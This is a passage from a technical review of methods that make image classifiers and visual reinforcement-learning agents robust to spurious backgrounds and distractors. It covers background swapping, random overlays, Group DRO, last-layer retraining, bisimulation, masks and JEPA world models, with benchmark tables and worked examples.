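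*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) introduces AutoBackSwap, a method that automates most of the work of swapping backgrounds in photographs. In a few hundred training images, people mark which squares of a coarse grid contain the object. A network learns from these examples to find the object in the other images, and a generative model fills the hole left by removing each object. During training, the software resizes, shifts and rotates each object at random and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class. If the classes were cows and camels, each animal would then appear on grass half the time, so the background would no longer predict the label.

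The researchers tested AutoBackSwap and several other methods on Waterbirds, once with the full training set and once without the rare combinations (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water). The table gives worst-group accuracy. Chang and colleagues' method also edits backgrounds but needs an exact outline of every object. Group DRO and DFR, explained below, change the training objective.

| Method | Full training set | No rare combinations |
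|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Heavy general-purpose augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

AutoBackSwap does almost as well without the rare combinations because it creates them itself. The heavy augmentation mixed pairs of images, pasted pieces of one into another and changed colours at random. It left the link between bird and background in place and reduced performance on the worst group. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that it strengthened the network's bias towards the background, but did not test this.

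AutoBackSwap depends more on finding the object than on filling the hole it leaves. Replacing the generative model with simple fillings, such as the image's average colour, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Marking too many squares as part of the bird did little harm, but marking too few did much more, probably because parts of the bird then stayed in the background.

AutoBackSwap also helped on most of the *Spawrious* tests, which put dog breeds on unfamiliar backgrounds. In the hardest version, it raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3%. CLIP reached 79.9% there without any training on the task, so a model with broad pretraining can still do better than a specialised method. AutoBackSwap cannot remove cues on the object itself, such as its colour, and it removes background information that might be useful in normal conditions.

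Training on altered images has so far been less successful for GUI agents. In GUI-Perturbed, a small adapter trained on zoomed pages became no more robust to zoom.

### Random overlays

Random overlay augmentation does not require anyone to locate the object. It blends a random photograph ε into the whole training image o:

o′ = α·ε + (1 − α)·o

With the usual α of 0.5, a pixel of brightness 200 blended with a photograph pixel of brightness 100 becomes 150. The agent stays visible at half its normal contrast, while everything around it changes between training steps.

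Overlaying photographs on training images can make reinforcement learning unstable, so a method called SVEA uses the overlays in only part of the training. Its critic, the network that predicts how much reward an action will bring, receives both the clean image and the overlaid one. Training pushes both predictions toward the same target, which comes from clean images, so the critic learns to predict the same reward with or without the photograph. The network that chooses actions trains only on clean images.

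Song, Choi and colleagues, in *A Simple Framework for Generalization in Visual RL under Dynamic Scene Perturbations*, noticed a weakness in this approach. The agent receives three consecutive frames so that it can detect motion, but the overlay puts the same still photograph into all three. The agent never has to ignore something that moves. Their method, SimGRL, cuts three overlapping pieces from a larger photograph, each shifted by the same random amount from the last:

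oᵢ′ = α·εᵢ + (1 − α)·oᵢ, where εᵢ starts at (h₁ + (i − 1)·dh, w₁ + (i − 1)·dw)

SimGRL adds a background that appears to slide in a random direction. It also processes each frame separately before combining them, because agents that combined the raw frames often focused on the moving figure's latest position even in older frames.

The agents trained on plain backgrounds and were tested with videos playing behind the figure. The table shows average scores over six tasks, each with a maximum of 1,000. Only the easy test keeps the ground visible.

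| Method | Change to training | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | Shifts images by a few pixels | 564 | 116 |
| SVEA | Adds a still overlay | 749 | 410 |
| SGQN | Adds a still overlay and saliency guidance | 804 | 649 |
| SimGRL | Adds a sliding overlay and processes frames separately | 831 | 750 |

Each of SimGRL's two changes alone produced most of the improvement over SVEA. However, the advantage seems specific to moving backgrounds. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) tested the same methods with seven kinds of visual change, including new lighting and camera positions. SimGRL averaged 710 on simulated control tasks, slightly less than SVEA's 726. On robot manipulation tasks, it scored 40, about half of SVEA's 83.

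### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so rare combinations have little influence. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, minimises the loss on the worst group instead:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

θ is the network's parameters, and L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g, such as cows on sand. If the average loss in the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels is 0.1 on each of the two usual pairings, 3.0 on cows on sand and 2.5 on camels on grass, the ordinary objective is about 0.23, while the Group DRO objective is 3.0.

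The algorithm gives each group a weight. After each step, it multiplies each weight by e^(η·L_g), where η is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η = 0.1 and the losses above, ten steps would multiply the ratio of the weight for cows on sand to the weight for cows on grass by about 18.

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on the full Waterbirds set from 74.9% to 82.2%. When the training data lacked the rare combinations of bird and background, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, since it can only give more weight to groups in the data. Memorisation also limits the method, because once a large network fits every training image, the loss is near zero in every group and the objective no longer favours core features over the cue.

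Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a trained network, which computes a weighted sum of the features extracted by the earlier layers. Suppose one feature represents the bird's shape and another the scenery. In a small dataset where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, the scenery predicts the kind of bird correctly only half the time. Retraining on this dataset therefore lowers the scenery's weight, and the classifier relies on shape. In the two-input model, this is the case p = 0.5, where the upper limit on the cue's weight is zero.

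DFR can only work if the earlier layers already represent the core feature. Its 90.7% on Waterbirds is good evidence that they do in that case, and that ordinary training had mainly given the features the wrong weights. In a study by Fatima and colleagues, last-layer retraining did little for small objects in unusual positions, perhaps because the network had not extracted enough information about them. It also failed on Roder and Schweighofer's artificial vehicle pictures, where its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%, compared with 87.2% for AutoBackSwap. But the training data did not include the combinations in the test, so this failure does not show whether the features were missing.

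### Treating images as alike when they have the same consequences

In control tasks, rewards and later events provide another way to identify irrelevant detail. Bisimulation treats two images as alike if they lead to the same rewards and the same next states. A bisimulation metric measures how far apart they are:

d(z, z′) = |r(z) − r(z′)| + γ·W₁(P(z), P(z′))

Here z and z′ represent the two images, r is the expected reward under the agent's policy, and P is the probability distribution of the next state. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

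Suppose two images show a robot in the same place with different wallpaper. Their rewards and next states are the same, so the distance d between them is 0. If two other images have the same wallpaper, but their rewards are 1 and 0 and their next states are 2 units apart, then with γ = 0.9 the distance is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Training encourages the encoder, the network that turns images into representations, to place the representations at these distances from each other. Information about the wallpaper doesn't help it do this, so the encoder can discard it.

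This does not remove every spurious cue. In *Sonic*, the clouds slide as the player advances, so images with different clouds usually have different consequences. An encoder could therefore reproduce the right distances by tracking the clouds.

### Why the distance between representations matters

*Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit on how much reward an agent can lose when a distractor alters its images. Let φ(s) be the encoder's representation of a clean image s, and φ(f(s)) its representation of the same image with the distractor. Let ϱ be the largest distance between the two over all images.

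The researchers assume that a small change in representation causes only a limited change in action, at most L_π per unit, and that the reward changes by at most L_r per unit change in action. The distractor can then change the reward by at most L_r·L_π·ϱ at each step. Adding up the discounted steps from 0 to T gives

gap in return ≤ L_r·L_π·ϱ·(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ).

For example, with L_r = 1, L_π = 2, ϱ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and a long episode, the gap is at most about 20. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the highest possible return is about 100, so the agent loses at most about a fifth of it. With ϱ = 0.5, the limit on the gap is 100, about as large as the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing.

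The full result also has terms for differences in starting positions and physics, and for the limited number of training episodes. Lyu and colleagues single out ϱ because developers can influence it but usually cannot control the physical differences.

The proof has a gap. It compares rewards with and without the distractor at the same sequence of states, but an agent that acts differently soon reaches different states. Accounting for this adds another term, also proportional to ϱ, that can grow quickly with episode length. The main conclusion therefore still holds, but the true guarantee is weaker than the formula implies.

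A small ϱ does not guarantee good performance. An encoder that gives every image the same representation has a ϱ of zero, but an agent that uses it performs equally badly with and without distractors. Researchers call this representation collapse, and methods that remove irrelevant detail need a way to prevent it.

### Masks and saliency guidance

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that dims irrelevant pixels before the agent receives the image. For each pixel, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the pixel multiplied by that number. The network is trained only on the critic's prediction error, which rises if the dimming hides something that affects the reward, so nobody has to label the relevant pixels. The network adds only 0.2% to the number of parameters.

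The mask helped only when combined with random overlays. The next table shows average scores on the hard video backgrounds for six tasks, a slightly different set from the one above.

| | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| No overlay in training | 175 | 183 |
| Random overlay in training | 481 | 664 |

On a fixed background, an irrelevant pixel always has the same value and does no harm, so training does not push the mask to dim it. Overlays change the pixel's value without changing the reward, so the critic predicts better when the mask hides it. Grooten and colleagues also trained a physical robot arm to move its camera towards a red circle on a monitor, and report that MaDi improved the arm's performance even with videos playing in the background.

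SGQN calculates saliency, or how strongly each pixel affects the critic's prediction. It keeps the top few per cent of pixels and trains an additional network to reproduce the resulting mask. The critic is also trained to give similar predictions for the full image and the masked one. If the critic relies on the background, the mask will keep the background, which could reinforce the mistake. SGQN is also sensitive to the share of pixels it keeps, which developers have to set.

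It is unclear from published scores which of these methods is best, because the same method can score very differently in different comparisons. On the task of spinning an object with a finger, with the easy video backgrounds, SGQN scored 956 in the comparison by Song and colleagues but 592 in the one by Grooten and colleagues. That gap is larger than most of the differences between methods.

Masks can hide scenery, but an agent with a mask, like the object-centric Atari agents, can still rely on the wrong object.

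### World models in 2026

A world model learns to predict what will happen after each action, and an agent can plan by trying out sequences of actions in it. Many recent world models are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the representation of the next image instead of its pixels. Predicting representations should make it easier to ignore irrelevant detail. But a background that never changes is easy to predict, so a JEPA can lower its training loss by representing the background instead of the things the agent controls.

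JEPA-Bisim, by Toso and colleagues, adds a bisimulation encoder to DINO-WM, a world model that uses a frozen image encoder. The new encoder compresses each image patch from 384 numbers to 32. The researchers left out the reward part of the bisimulation metric so that the model could learn without rewards. Without that part, a collapsed representation satisfies the metric perfectly, so they added a term that keeps the representations spread out. This term discounts the direction in which the pretrained features vary most, because that direction mainly reflected the background. Some of the robustness may therefore come from this step rather than from bisimulation.

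In the maze, JEPA-Bisim reached the goal in 39 of 50 trials on both the usual background and the strong colour gradient. On the gradient, DINO-WM succeeded in 24 trials and domain randomization in 32. JEPA-Bisim's advantage over DINO-WM is clear, but its advantage over domain randomization could be due to chance. The second task was to push a T-shaped block after training on only 1,000 examples. Moving distractors reduced DINO-WM's successes from 24 to 6 and JEPA-Bisim's from 18 to 15, so JEPA-Bisim was more robust to distractors but less successful without them.

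*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) divides the representation into a controllable part, which the agent's actions can affect, and a part they cannot affect. The model predicts the controllable part from its current value and the action, and predicts the other part without the action. It also infers the agent's action from two successive values of the controllable part, while an opposing loss removes information about the action from the other part. The agent plans using only the controllable part.

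The distractors were coloured rectangles that moved along the edges of the image without covering the task. The table shows success rates with no rectangles and with two. LeWM is the JEPA that Byrd and colleagues started from. SMWM also learns to identify the action but does not divide the representation.

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move a thin arm to a target | 86% → 7% | 66% → 10% | 61% → 48% |
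| PushT: push a T-shaped block | 96% → 1% | 83% → 86% | 78% → 87% |
| Cube: move a cube with a robot arm | 74% → 42% | 84% → 84% | 81% → 85% |
| TwoRoom: move between two rooms | 87% → 33% | 99% → 98% | 95% → 95% |

Most of CF-JEPA's improvement over LeWM came from learning to identify the action, since SMWM did about as well as CF-JEPA on three of the four tasks. Dividing the representation made a clear difference on Reacher, and on two other tasks once there were many rectangles. With 64 rectangles in PushT, CF-JEPA succeeded 57% of the time and SMWM 27%. On clean images, CF-JEPA's success rate was lower than LeWM's by 25 points on Reacher and 18 points on PushT.

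The models in the distractor tests had also trained with rectangles, so these results do not show how an agent reacts when distractors first appear after training. The Cube results are weak evidence about vision, because success stayed the same even when the researchers moved the camera so that the robot was out of the picture. The controller needed only the image of the goal.

The things an agent can control are also not always the things that matter to it. A driver cannot control a traffic light, so a planner that discarded everything uncontrollable would ignore it. Conversely, the clouds in *Sonic* respond to the player's actions, so they could be classed as controllable even though they are irrelevant. Byrd and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the uncontrollable part of the scene never affects the rest, which would be untrue for a robot working beside a person.

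VIGOR, by Park and colleagues, applies the idea behind the representation-distance result more directly. It shifts every image in a training batch slightly and adds a random overlay to half of them. The model predicts several steps ahead from both halves, and its predictions have to match the representations of the later images without overlays. A second loss reduces the distance between the representations of the same image with and without an overlay, which is the distance ϱ measures.

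The agents were trained on clean scenes and then tested on the seven kinds of visual change mentioned earlier. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 are ordinary world-model agents. SRM, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, masks random parts of an image's frequency spectrum during training.

| Agent | Simulated control | Robot manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
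| SRM | 752 | 92 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 768 | 98 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 778 | 132 |

VIGOR improved both world models. Its lead over SRM on manipulation is 44% by the ordinary mean but only 16% by the interquartile mean. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, so the best runs account for much of the lead. Matching the predictions mattered most. On two tasks, VIGOR kept 46% of its manipulation score without that loss and 88% without the other. Applying strong overlays to every image, instead of half of them, cut the score on two control tasks by more than half. World models seem to need some clean images because an error in the first representation carries over into every later prediction.

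VIGOR also worked when other augmentations replaced the overlay, but it still has difficulty with camera rotations, which change the scene's geometry as well as its appearance.

### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Real data usually contain several spurious cues, and a remedy may address only some of them. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) showed that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that there was still no theory of when this happens.

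The earlier two-input model shows one way this can happen if we add a third cue. Suppose the core feature has strength 1, the background 3 and a watermark 2, and all three always agree in training. Gradient descent from zero gives them weights in the ratio 1 to 3 to 2. If a developer then retrains the model with random backgrounds, the background's weight stays at zero and the other two keep the ratio 1 to 2. The table gives the score for the right answer, up to a constant factor in each column.

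| Test photograph | Original training | Random backgrounds in training |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1 + 9 + 4 = 14 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Background reversed | 1 − 9 + 4 = −4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Watermark reversed | 1 + 9 − 4 = 6 | 1 − 4 = −3 |

The retrained model no longer fails on reversed backgrounds, but it now fails when the watermark is reversed. The original model relied more on the background than on the watermark. A developer who tested only the backgrounds would think the problem was fixed.

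*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticises the usual evaluation of remedies because showing that a model avoids a known shortcut does not show that it uses the core feature. One response is to address several cues at once, but their interactions are hard to predict. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes such a method for transformers, suggests that adding a weak shortcut may sometimes reduce a model's reliance on a strong one, but leaves the question to later work.

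### How the remedies perform with scarce data

Researchers often test these methods under favourable conditions, with known cues and enough images of every combination of cue and class to tune the settings. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods under conditions closer to those in medicine, with scarce training data, an extremely strong spurious correlation, and the same correlation in the validation images used to choose settings.

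Two of the methods were Group DRO and DFR. The other three use techniques for explaining a network's decisions:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue and removes it. This works best if the core feature lies at a right angle to that direction. If the angle is only 30 degrees, the core feature loses half its strength too.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalises the network during further training for being sensitive to it.
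- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) makes small changes to an image that reverse the network's answer, and adds such images to the training data to break the correlation.

The explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. This ranking calls for caution because Bender, who co-wrote the study, was also first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, and because the study applied Group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training. Each experiment also involved only one cue with two values, so the study could not show whether correcting one shortcut strengthened another. Delzer and Bender also cite earlier independent comparisons in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods.

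The finding about validation data probably matters more in practice than the ranking. The validation sets contained too few images from the rare groups to identify the best settings reliably. Choosing settings by average accuracy doesn't solve this, because it can favour models that rely on the shortcut.

### The need to label the cue

Four of the five methods in that comparison also need group labels, which record both an image's class and whether the cue is present. Group DRO uses them to compute its objective, DFR to assemble its balanced dataset, and the two ClArC methods to find the cue's direction. Just Train Twice, a related method, avoids the need for group labels on the training set by first training an ordinary network and then giving more weight to the images it got wrong. According to *Peel, Don't Whack*, it still needs group labels for the validation images.

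Delzer and Bender tested whether software could supply the labels by running each of the four methods once with correct labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy makes a saliency map for every image and clusters similar maps. A person then inspects the clusters and identifies those that show the network using a spurious cue. This takes far less work than labelling each image, but SpRAy had difficulty when features were complex or the rare groups were very small.

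Methods without group labels still depend on someone's knowledge of the task. AutoBackSwap needs a few hundred marked objects and assumes that the background never determines the label. Random overlays assume that the right action stays the same when a faint photograph covers the whole scene, which may be false if the task depends on fine detail or exact colours. *Peel, Don't Whack* points out that some knowledge of this kind is necessary. Two causal explanations can fit the training data equally well but imply that different features will remain reliable, so no algorithm can identify the spurious one from those data alone.
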